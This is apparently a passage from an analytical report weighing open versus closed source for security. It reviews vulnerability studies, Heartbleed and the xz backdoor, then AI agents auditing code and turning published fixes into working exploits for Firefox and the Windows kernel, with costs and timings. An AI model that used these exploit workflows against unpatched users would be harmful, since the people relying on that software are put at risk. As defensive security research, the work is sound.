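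The main evidence on the other side came from Sam Ransbotham of Boston College. According to LinuxInsider's *FOSS*, he analysed 400 million alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for signs of attack, at 960 clients of a security company over two years. He classified the software behind each vulnerability as open or closed. Attackers tried to exploit flaws in open-source software about three days sooner than flaws in closed-source software, and their attempts reached roughly 50% more of the potential targets.

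Ransbotham's plausible explanation was that visible source code makes a flaw easier to exploit. If he is right, the source helps attackers even after a flaw is public and they no longer have to find it. He also found that attacks came sooner and spread further once security companies had released a signature, the pattern a detection system uses to recognise an attack. He suggested that attackers were reverse-engineering the signatures. So attackers had sources of information other than the code, and these were available for closed products too.

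In *Open Source Not Exploited More Often*, a security practitioner who signs as dave (2010) objected that nobody should draw such conclusions from the data without much more analysis, and expected better analysis to contradict them. Some caution is warranted, because alerts record attempts, many of which fail, and detection systems are much better at recognising attacks that have already been described. The open and closed products also differed in what they did and who ran them. Even if the source code caused the whole effect, a head start of three days is small compared with the months that many users took to install a fix.

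### Did many eyes find the flaws?

Raymond's claim about "enough eyeballs" is hard to test because nobody keeps a record of who reads public code. As a substitute, Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams (2009) counted how many developers had changed each file in the Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 kernel, the core of the operating system. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as files changed by fewer.

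This result shows that heavy participation doesn't guarantee safety, and that the number of contributors is a bad measure of how carefully anyone has checked the code. It doesn't refute Raymond, because developers who change a file are writing code as well as reading it, and each change can add a flaw. The files that attract many developers also tend to be large, complicated and important, and people hunting for flaws probably look there first.

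How long flaws survive is a more direct measure. *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure* (Schneier, 2020) cites figures from GitHub, the largest host of public code. Vulnerabilities in open-source projects went undetected for over four years on average, and were then usually fixed in just over a month. Schryen thought OpenBSD's figure of 2.6 years "seems to refute" Raymond's argument. It does count against the idea that all flaws in public code are shallow. But neither source gives a comparable figure for closed programs, so we can't tell from them whether the same flaws would have lasted more or less time in closed code.

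The best-known example of public code review missing a flaw is Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, the open-source library that encrypted much of the web's traffic. A computer could check that a secure connection was still open by sending a "heartbeat" message, which contained a short piece of text and its length, and the computer at the other end would send the text back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim that it was 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or private keys.

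The faulty version of OpenSSL came out in March 2012, and the public learned of the flaw in April 2014. Anyone could have read the faulty code during those two years. Hardly anyone was looking, because OpenSSL had only a handful of developers and very little money, though many companies relied on it. Then a Google engineer and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the flaw independently at about the same time.

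OpenSSL received much more attention after the Heartbleed vulnerability was disclosed. According to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), by the end of 2016 the number of changes per month had tripled, the code had become much less complex, and people had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Public code allowed outsiders to contribute, but it took Heartbleed to get them to do so. A project whose code nobody reads may therefore have many flaws that a moderate effort would find.

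The xz backdoor is a different kind of case because someone planted it deliberately. XZ Utils is a small open-source compression tool included in most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan submitted useful work for about two years, gained the trust of the overstretched maintainer, and became a maintainer too. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could give an attacker control of some Linux systems through their remote login program.

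Reading the public source would probably not have revealed the xz backdoor. The harmful code sat in the repository disguised as compressed test files, which nobody would read as text. The script that unpacked it and built it into the program was only in the release archive, the package that Linux distributors download. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who wasn't auditing xz, caught the backdoor about five weeks after the release because remote logins were taking half a second longer than they should.

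Openness still helped once Freund was suspicious. He could take the release apart, compare it with the repository and publish what he found, and other people could start checking Jia Tan's earlier contributions the same day. By then, the backdoor had reached only test versions and a few frequently updated editions of Linux. But open development had also let an unknown person become a maintainer. A company can hire a saboteur too, and if its code were closed, outsiders would have no repository to compare with the release.

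### How often two people find the same flaw

Fixing a flaw hinders an attacker only if he has found it or would have found it later. In Anderson's example of a million flaws, the defender's 1,000 fixes almost never included the one the attacker had found. The value of defensive searching therefore depends largely on the rate of rediscovery, which is how often independent searchers find the same flaw. This rate is the p in Rescorla's formula.

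Two studies in 2017 tried to measure how often outsiders find the same flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND, used records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group that develops them. It checked which of the flaws other people had found and made public. The average flaw stayed undisclosed for 6.9 years after the group found it, and after a year outsiders had found and disclosed only about 5.7% of a stockpile. At that rate, an attacker with 20 zero-days would lose about one a year.

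In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris got a much higher figure. They looked for duplicate reports among over 4,300 vulnerabilities from the records of Firefox, Chrome, OpenSSL and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws have at least two independent discoverers within a year. At that rate, the attacker would lose three or four of his 20 flaws.

The two studies sampled different kinds of flaws, which explains much of the gap. RAND studied flaws that specialists had kept secret and turned into working exploits, so its sample probably included few of the easy flaws that other people find quickly. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied flaws reported to vendors, in popular products where many researchers were competing for rewards. Both studies also missed anyone who found a flaw and told nobody. Attackers usually tell nobody, so neither figure directly measures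 how often defenders and attackers find the same flaw.

The difference matters a great deal for Rescorla's question. If a program is used for ten years, a constant rate of 5.7% a year gives a 44% chance of rediscovery over that time. If every rediscoverer is an attacker, as Rescorla assumed, disclosure is worthwhile only when secret attacks would do at least 1.25 times as much damage as public ones. At 15% a year, the chance is 80%, and disclosure is worthwhile when secret attacks would do at least a quarter as much damage as public ones.

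Rescorla's low estimate of p also depended on the assumption that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next. Ozment (2005) tested this on OpenBSD in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. According to Schryen's summary, rediscoveries were correlated, and Ozment took this as an argument for disclosure. Heartbleed fits that pattern, since two teams found the two-year-old flaw at almost the same time. New tools and new ideas about where to look can lead many people to examine the same code at once. A researcher who finds a flaw then has good reason to think that somebody else is about to find it.

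### Why counts of vulnerabilities can't settle the dispute

Nearly all of these studies start from lists of published vulnerabilities, and people on both sides of the dispute quote such lists. But the number of published flaws depends on how many exist, what share of them people find, and what share of those they publish. Suppose one program has 1,000 flaws, of which testers find 5%, and another has 200, of which testers find 40%. If both vendors publish everything, the first program has 50 published flaws and the second has 80. The second looks worse, although it started with far fewer flaws and has fewer left.

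After Heartbleed, people started looking for flaws in OpenSSL and found 91 more, a count that on its own would suggest the code's quality had collapsed. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* concludes that a low count may only mean that a project puts little effort into finding flaws. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that at Mozilla and the web server project Tomcat, the number of people committing security fixes rose and fell with the number of fixes, so it is hard to tell whether a year with few fixes had fewer flaws or fewer people working on them. The surge in recorded vulnerabilities in 2026 is ambiguous in the same way.

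Attention also varies with the kind of code. Of the OpenBSD versions, 2.4 had the most reported flaws per line, with 33 per million new or changed lines, against 8.6 for the original code. That version introduced OpenSSL and another security component, and Ozment and Schechter couldn't tell whether security code contains more flaws or attracts more people who look for them. New programs can have few reported flaws because they are unfamiliar. In Schryen's sample, Office 2003, Oracle, DB2 and Apache 2 had no published flaws for between 202 and 460 days after release. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) called this early period without published flaws the honeymoon effect and attributed it mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with new software. A first year without published flaws is therefore poor evidence that a program's code is good.

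Reporting habits distort the counts further. OpenBSD's developers fixed many flaws in an early audit without reporting them, which is why Ozment and Schechter started their study later. A closed-source vendor can more easily leave fixes unreported, since outsiders can't read its list of changes. Database staff also add noise. Rescorla found a spike of entries dated 31 December 1999, which he attributed to an end-of-year clean-up, and Oracle's first ten flaws in Schryen's data all have the same date in August 2004.

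Popularity affects both how much people search software for vulnerabilities and how much they attack it. When Anderson wrote, Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. In his model, more users mean more testing, so Windows should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable, but it plainly wasn't. He guessed that Linux compensated with better code or more effective testers. Equal counts were compatible with a considerable advantage for Linux, but this depends on treating each user as a tester of roughly equal value, and few Windows users were.

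Even the choice of what to count can reverse a ranking. Firefox 2 had 167 published flaws and Internet Explorer 7 had 74, but 34 of Firefox's had no patch, compared with 49 of Internet Explorer's. None of these studies measured λ, the source-access factor. To do that, researchers would need to give the same software to two equally skilled groups, only one of which has the source code, and count the flaws each group finds.

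More recent research has not filled the gap. The UK government commissioned the University of Greenwich to review cyber security research on open-source software and open-source AI from 2020 to 2026. *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI* (Vasudevan, Piazza and colleagues, 2026) screened 14,561 academic records and found 43 that met its criteria. It also drew on 172 documents from security agencies, standards bodies and open-source organisations, and analysed GitHub and Hugging Face, a site where developers publish AI models. Systematic reviews normally discard most of what they screen, but 43 studies is still a thin base for two large subjects. The review reported significant gaps in the evidence, above all on how producers of open-source AI govern it before others build on it.

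## What do machine auditors find when they can read the source?

AI agents that can read the source code now find real flaws, some severe, in programs that people and fuzzing tools had already checked for decades. The totals in the news are less reliable, because most count reports that nobody has checked yet. It is unclear whether auditors of well-maintained programs are starting to run out of flaws to find.

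### How an agent audits a program

Carlini and colleagues run Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found the FFmpeg flaw, on a program and its source code inside a container, a sealed environment with no internet connection. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that parses data from the internet might get a 5. The researchers then start a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest rated. Giving the agents different files makes it less likely that hundreds of them will find the same flaw.

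Each agent gets little instruction beyond a request to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code, guesses what could go wrong, and runs the program to test the guess, adding debugging code if it needs to. It then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with steps to reproduce it. Another agent reads the report and judges whether the flaw is real and matters to more than a handful of users. People check the most severe flaws before Anthropic reports them to the maintainers.

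The 27-year-old flaw that the model found in OpenBSD is an example of the guessing. When two computers exchange data, the receiver can tell the sender which stretches of data have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible but didn't check the start, which was usually harmless. The system would also crash if one report both removed the only gap on the list and added a new one after it. This would normally be impossible, because the start of the stretch would have to be both below the gap and above everything acknowledged so far. But OpenBSD compared positions by subtracting 32-bit numbers, so if an attacker sets the start about two billion away from the real data, both subtractions overflow and both conditions come out true.

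A fixed-rule scanner or random inputs would probably miss a flaw like that, but older tools already did much of the remaining work. Fuzzers save the inputs that cause crashes, group similar crashes, and use the same memory checker as AI agents, AddressSanitizer. The new steps that agents add are forming a guess from what the code is supposed to do, building a test for that guess, and explaining the result.

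Daniel Stenberg leads curl, an open-source tool for transferring data with over twenty billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), he writes that AI tools can notice when a function doesn't do what its comment describes, or when code breaks the network protocol it is meant to follow. He has seen them report only familiar kinds of mistakes.

AI auditing became practical once models could run tests. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had earlier asked GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read risky code without running it, but got too many false alarms to use the method widely. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the improvement to better models and to agents that can create and run test cases, then drop any suspected bug they can't reproduce. Mozilla built its own auditing system on top of its existing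 fuzzing system.

### Do agents find what fuzzing misses?

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the largest controlled test. In the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' systems worked on real open-source programs for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the programs, mostly handmade and inspired by past vulnerabilities, so that the models couldn't just recall the answers. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and patched 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, on a different set of tasks, teams had found 37%.

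The systems also ran fuzzers, so the score doesn't show how much the AI contributed. To find out, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same flaws, three times for up to six hours. It found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The test favored the fuzzer because they aimed it only at entry points that led to a flaw.

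The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that advantage to language models. Triggering these flaws often required input that random changes rarely produce, such as a valid spreadsheet or a correctly compressed file. For 15 of the 22, the organisers had shown the systems a recent change to the code and asked them to examine it. Examining a change is much easier than auditing a whole program, but it is a realistic task because anyone can read the changes to an open-source project.

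Many of the failures were ordinary engineering problems. The systems that came second and third stopped working partway through, and others crashed or ran out of disk space. Some removed duplicates too aggressively, treating five separate memory errors in one function as a single flaw. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a reliable system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three. The results therefore probably underestimate what the same models could have found in better-built systems.

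Earlier evidence came from Big Sleep, an agent built by Google's Project Zero security team and its DeepMind AI laboratory. In 2024 the agent found a memory error in SQLite, a database used in most phones and browsers, before the faulty code reached an official release. The researchers had given it recent changes to the code and asked it to look for similar problems that remained. They then fuzzed SQLite for 150 hours of processor time without finding the flaw again. In August 2025 Google announced that the agent had found 20 more flaws, mostly in open-source programs such as FFmpeg. A human expert checked each report before Google sent it, so we can learn little from the number about how often the agent was wrong.

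The Firefox results are more convincing on this point because Mozilla had fuzzed the browser heavily for years. AI found one flaw that could be triggered by a very small test page containing an HTML table with more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed a 16-bit number. Another flaw was 20 years old. Several let code escape from the sandbox, the restricted process in which Firefox runs each website. Mozilla calls such flaws notoriously difficult to find by fuzzing.

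### What does an audit cost?

DARPA gave the average cost as about $152 per competition task. A successful task could be a triggered flaw, a patch, a correct verdict on somebody else's report, or a bundle linking these together, so $152 is not the average cost of finding a flaw. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams spent a total of $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. DARPA counted 54 planted flaws and 18 real ones, which makes the total about $5,000 per distinct flaw. That figure includes the cost of writing patches and of duplicated work, since the seven teams often found the same flaws.

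Carlini and colleagues found the OpenBSD flaw by making about a thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. They also spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg.

For an attacker who wants that one OpenBSD flaw and doesn't know where it is, the better estimate is therefore closer to $20,000 than to $50. That flaw, the most critical found in the thousand runs, would only have let the attacker crash the machine. A defender can use all the findings, so each costs perhaps a few hundred dollars. Neither figure includes the time people spend checking the findings and fixing the flaws.

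These amounts are small for a software company or a criminal group but may be too much for a volunteer. A project also needs to repeat the audit as its code and the models change.

### How many of the reports are real, and how many are severe?

The number of findings in Anthropic's first audit of Firefox depends heavily on what people count. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks of work with Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 reported its first memory error after twenty minutes. By the time people had checked and submitted that error, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. The team scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports.

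All 112 reports described real bugs, according to Carlini and colleagues, but only 22 of the bugs were vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of those high severity, which is equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

The table compares that audit with two others from 2026. The middle row covers only flaws that Mythos Preview itself had rated high or critical.

| Audit | AI reports | Checked by people | Real vulnerabilities | High or critical |
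|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, Opus 4.6 | 112 | 112 | 22 | 14 |
| Over 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview | 6,202 | 1,752 | 1,587 | 1,094 |
| curl, Mythos Preview | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The middle row comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using Mythos Preview to secure important software. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws of every severity in open-source projects. Of the flaws it rated severe that people had checked, 9% were false and another 28% were real but less serious than rated. The model had done better in a smaller sample in April, when outside experts agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of 198 reports.

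Reviewers confirmed 62% of the reports they checked as severe flaws. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 reports and estimated that nearly 3,900 would be confirmed as severe. This assumes that the unchecked reports are as likely to be confirmed as the checked ones. If reviewers took the most convincing reports first, the estimate is too high.

The programme's roughly 50 partners, which audit their own software, had together found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by then. Anthropic didn't say how many of these had been confirmed. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, gave the most detail of any partner. It had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe, and considered the rate of false reports lower than that of human testers.

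By 2 November, Anthropic's own scans of open-source software with Mythos Preview and other Claude models had raised the total to 37,966 candidate flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to the maintainers of 680 projects, but only 629 of the flaws had a patch.

These categories are loose. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that nobody has checked yet. A confirmed flaw may be one that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Of the reports sent to maintainers, Anthropic sent 3,225 directly, without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its own earlier finds.

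Outsiders have been sceptical of the figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the findings but thought there was "something fishy" about data showing patches for so few of them, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer. It also counted more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones.

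Anthropic keeps the details of unfixed flaws private to protect users, but it publishes a hash of each report, a short code computed from the text. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text hasn't changed since, which addresses the suspicion that Anthropic invented the findings later. The hash doesn't show that an unreleased report is correct, so for now the 6,009 reviewed flaws are much better evidence than the 37,966 candidates.

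Firefox 150, released in April, is the clearest case of a software maker confirming what a machine auditor found. In that version, Mozilla fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found, and rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in total that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

Mozilla rates a flaw's severity mainly by the kind of crash it causes, and usually doesn't try to build an exploit. The 180 flaws are serious weaknesses that Mozilla was right to fix, but in most cases an attacker would need to combine several flaws to take over the browser.

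Anthropic notes that 271 is over ten times as many as Opus 4.6 found for Firefox 148. The increase is only partly due to the new model, because Mozilla had in the meantime built its own auditing system, which covered more kinds of flaw, with help from the engineers who received the reports.

A test by Carlini and colleagues better isolates the model's contribution. They ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points to open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two mildest levels, and in ten programs it reached the top level, complete control of what the program does next. The newer model is clearly better, but a single run still very rarely found a flaw that serious.

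### From junk reports to useful ones

In 2025, maintainers mostly knew AI auditing as a source of junk reports. Stenberg's *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop* describes long, confidently worded reports of vulnerabilities that didn't exist, some of which cited made-up functions. Volunteers spent hours disproving reports that took a minute to produce. Curl paid rewards for valid reports, so sending many bad ones could still be worthwhile.

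According to LWN, Stenberg first asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He then banned offenders, who could return the next day with new accounts, and tried shaming them in public, which helped a little. Curl ended the rewards at the start of February 2026.

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April junk was no longer a problem, although reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025 and almost all involved AI. The curl team was confirming 15% to 16% as vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than in 2024, before the surge in reports began. Many more of the rest described real bugs that weren't security problems.

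The end of the rewards probably explains some of the change, since it removed the reason to send junk. It can't explain all of it, because maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Python, Git and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Mozilla's engineers also say that AI reports to open-source projects went from "unwanted slop" to good bug reports within a few months.

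ISRG, the non-profit behind the free web certificate service Let's Encrypt, likewise says that a project could expect most of the AI reports it received in 2025 to be junk, but can expect most of those it receives in 2026 to describe a real bug. ISRG warns that the reports still often misjudge how severe a flaw is or whether anyone could exploit it.

Useful reports may therefore describe mostly ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. When curl received a batch of 45 AI findings, Stenberg and his team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs. The last described the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to prevent.

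### Do repeated audits run out of flaws?

Curl is the best test so far, because several AI tools have examined the same well-maintained program one after another. Over eight to ten months, tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, probably including a dozen or more vulnerabilities. In May 2026, somebody with access to Mythos Preview ran it on curl's 178,000 lines and sent Stenberg the report.

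Mythos's report on curl listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. After several hours' work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were behaviours that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mostly marketing, but he called AI tools in general far better than any older code analyser. He also noted that flaws were becoming harder to find, as one would expect after so many fixes.

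The apparent depletion didn't last. Stenberg (2026) announced that curl's October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them the first rated high since 2023. Curl had published 188 vulnerabilities in total up to May, and the October release brought that to about 237, an increase of a quarter in five months.

Several things could explain this. The May audit was a single pass, and other people may have found better prompts or used better models since. Curl also accepted no vulnerability reports in July, to give its maintainers a rest, so some reports may have arrived later. Its developers had kept changing the code too, with 525 changes in the 70 days before the previous release. Stenberg's announcement didn't give the ages of the 22 flaws, so we can't tell how many Mythos Preview had missed in May and how many were new.

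As with the older OpenBSD data, nobody recorded how much searching was done. The May result is still useful evidence that one strong model may find little in code that others have already checked, but it doesn't show that there was little left to find.

Overlap between auditors would be a better measure. Suppose two auditors work independently and each finds 20 flaws. If they have 10 in common, the program probably had about 40 findable flaws in total, and if they have only 2 in common, it probably had about 200. Auditors who use the same model will tend to find the same flaws, which makes a program look more thoroughly searched than it is.

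Evidence of overlap is so far limited to scattered examples. VulnCheck found several flaws on Anthropic's list that had been patched before Anthropic reported them. In one case, AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. Stenberg also sees detailed duplicate reports that he thinks people could not have written independently. Overlap may well be higher than the 6% to 20% a year that researchers estimated for human searchers, but these examples don't give a rate.

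Fixing old flaws is also not enough, because programmers keep adding new ones. Suppose they add ten a month, audits catch eight before release, and the other two each remain for a year. The program will settle at about 24 flaws, however thorough the first clean-up was. Catching nine of the ten would halve that number, and so would finding the missed flaws after six months instead of a year.

Auditing changes before release is therefore at least as important as clearing the backlog. Mozilla plans to scan each change as it enters Firefox and expects this to work at least as well as scanning whole files. Systems in the AI Cyber Challenge did particularly well when they had a recent change to examine, which supports that expectation. Curl already uses AI reviewers on proposed changes, although Stenberg says some bugs still get through.

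A change can create a vulnerability without looking like a new feature. The FFmpeg flaw began in 2003 as a harmless mistake and became a vulnerability in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it. An auditor who had correctly dismissed the mistake in 2009 would have needed to check it again after that change.

Nobody has good figures for how many flaws AI-written code adds. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Hammond Pearce and colleagues had GitHub's Copilot complete programs in 89 situations chosen to provoke mistakes. They found about 40% of the results vulnerable, but the model is now very old. Zhang and colleagues had two agents write patches for the AI Cyber Challenge flaws using Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025). Among patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers judged 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's to be wrong. Some only hid the crash, and a few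 added new bugs. Current models write much better code, but they also write far more of it, so the total number of new flaws could rise or fall.

Mozilla's engineers are optimistic about Firefox and pleased with the trend, though they don't think they have found all its hidden flaws. ISRG assumes that a program has a finite number of vulnerabilities, and guesses that projects with enough money and motivation could remove as many as 95% of their existing ones by the end of 2026. It cites Firefox as a great example, but it can only guess at the percentage because nobody knows how many flaws Firefox started with. ISRG also expects that the vast majority of projects that lack the means or the will to audit themselves will become extremely vulnerable.

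ISRG's reading list includes an opposing essay by Alex Gaynor, *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*. ISRG accepts part of Gaynor's argument. It expects some projects to be overwhelmed by reports if they fix flaws one at a time, and wants them to move to programming languages such as Rust that prevent most memory errors. Those languages don't prevent every memory error. Mythos Preview found one in a program written in a memory-safe language, in a section where the programmers had to turn the protection off.

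Mozilla's audit logs are good evidence for removing whole kinds of flaw. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla locked the templates by default instead of fixing each route separately. When it later read the logs of its AI audits, it found the models had tried this kind of escape many times and failed.

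## How much protection remains when attackers have no source code?

Withholding source code still slows attackers who can download the program, but probably by less than it used to. Anderson cited an estimate that flaws in mature systems were three to five times harder to find without the source. Recent tests with AI agents suggest a factor between 1.1 and 3, though none measures it cleanly. Hosted services probably keep more protection, because outsiders have no copy of the program to study.

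### From binary to readable code

A compiler discards the comments, many of the names, and most of the types, from which a reader could learn that one number is a patient ID and another is a date. It also merges and rearranges code to make the program run faster, so the binary's structure no longer matches what the programmer wrote.

Analysts work backwards from the compiled program, using a disassembler to list the processor's instructions in readable form and then a decompiler to turn them into something that looks like source code. One such decompiler is Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency. Most of the logic survives this process. In the clinic program, the function fetch_letter might come back as FUN_00401a30, but an analyst could still spot the missing check.

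*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) describes a real example from the Windows printing service. In the decompiled code, a function takes an address stored 80 bytes into an object, frees the memory at that address, and stores a new address in the same place. The programmers' name for that field is gone, but the code still shows that the function doesn't lock the field first, so two simultaneous calls can leave Windows using memory it has already freed.

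Decompilers restore few of the names missing from compiled code. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three decompilers on 3,873 Windows functions. When the code used a field at a fixed position in an object, Ghidra supplied the field's name 2% of the time, Binary Ninja 9% and IDA Pro 14%. When the name is not supplied, the reader sees only a number giving the field's position.

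AI models can often guess the missing source code. Carlini and colleagues first have Mythos Preview rebuild plausible source code for a whole binary. They then give other agents both the rebuilt source and the original binary, and tell them to check their findings against the binary because the reconstruction can be wrong. *VulBinLLM* (2025) describes an earlier system of this kind, in which a model restores names, structure and comments before a second stage looks for flaws.

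Removing function names from a binary barely hinders the best models in working out what it does. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) tested models on binaries of 19 programs, averaging about 17,000 lines, that were written from scratch and kept private so that no model could have seen them in training. Removing function names cut the scores of the four weakest models by 50% to 71% and those of three stronger ones by 10% to 15%, but made no difference to the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

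Vendors can also protect a binary deliberately, for example by encrypting parts of it until they run. On a six-point scale, such protections cut Claude Fable 5.1's average score from 5.33 to 0.32, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 4.69 to 2.50. GPT-6 Astra's average fell by only 0.10, although each point cost 1.5 times as much. Its scores exclude 81 of the 262 binaries, largely because it refused the task on safety grounds. The test also measured how well the models understood the binaries, not whether they could find flaws in them. Even so, how well a binary conceals how it works now seems to depend mostly on which model the attacker has.

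### Turning fixes into exploits

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could use a published fix to attack people who hadn't installed it. Half of the experiment used Firefox, whose source code is public, and half used the Windows kernel, whose source code is not.

The Firefox test used 18 security fixes to the JavaScript engine, which runs the programs embedded in web pages. The model received the changed lines of source, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access. It first had to write an input that crashed the old version but not the new one, which would show that it had located the flaw and could trigger it. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret file the engine should not be able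 to reach.

The Windows half of the study used 21 fixes from January and February 2026, all for flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Each model received the binaries from before and after the fix, the function names that Microsoft publishes, a Ghidra decompilation, a list of differences between the two versions, and Microsoft's short public description of the flaw. It had to crash the kernel as an ordinary user and then take full control. In both halves, each model had three attempts at each task.

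| Mythos Preview's results | Firefox, with source | Windows kernel, without source |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
| Crash demonstrations | 14 | 18 |
| Time to first crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time to last crash | about 3 hours | under 6 hours |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |

On Windows, triggering the crashes cost about $2,200 in model fees and building the exploits cost $15,700, or roughly $2,000 per exploit. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered nearly as many crashes as Mythos Preview, 11 on Firefox and 15 on Windows, but produced only two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows. Microsoft had rated 14 of the Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them and built a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group.

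These times are short compared with the patch gap. The Firefox fixes were visible in the public source for a median of 19 days before users got the release, and Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in under an hour. On Windows, Microsoft's Autopatch service, which Xiao and colleagues took as a fairly quick case, typically needs seven days to offer an update to 90% of the devices in a fleet.

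Comparing 14 out of 18 with 18 out of 21 doesn't show that the source makes no difference, because the two halves of the experiment differ in too many other ways. A JavaScript engine and a kernel have different flaws and defences. The model had Microsoft's description of each Windows flaw but not Mozilla's advisory for each Firefox one. The Firefox exploits only had to break out of the engine running on its own, not out of the whole browser, while the Windows exploits had to take over the machine.

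A fix also shows where the flaw is, so the model had to understand some changed functions rather than search millions of lines of code. If lacking the source mainly makes flaws harder to locate, this experiment would barely detect the effect. The experiment therefore can't give a value for λ, but it is strong evidence that closed source no longer gives much protection to people who install fixes late.

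### Finding unknown flaws in closed programs

In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (April 2026), Schneier expected attackers to concentrate on open-source software, because flaws are easier to find in source code. He said it was unknown how well AI tools would perform against closed commercial products, but guessed that they would soon be able to find flaws using only a copy of the shipped product.

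On the same day, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview, working offline, had already found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. Some let an attacker crash servers remotely, some gave full control of a smartphone through its firmware, and others let an ordinary user take over a desktop computer. None had been fixed yet, so they withheld the details and published hashes of two reports. They gave no count, cost or failure rate, so their report is evidence that the model can find such flaws, but it doesn't show how easily.

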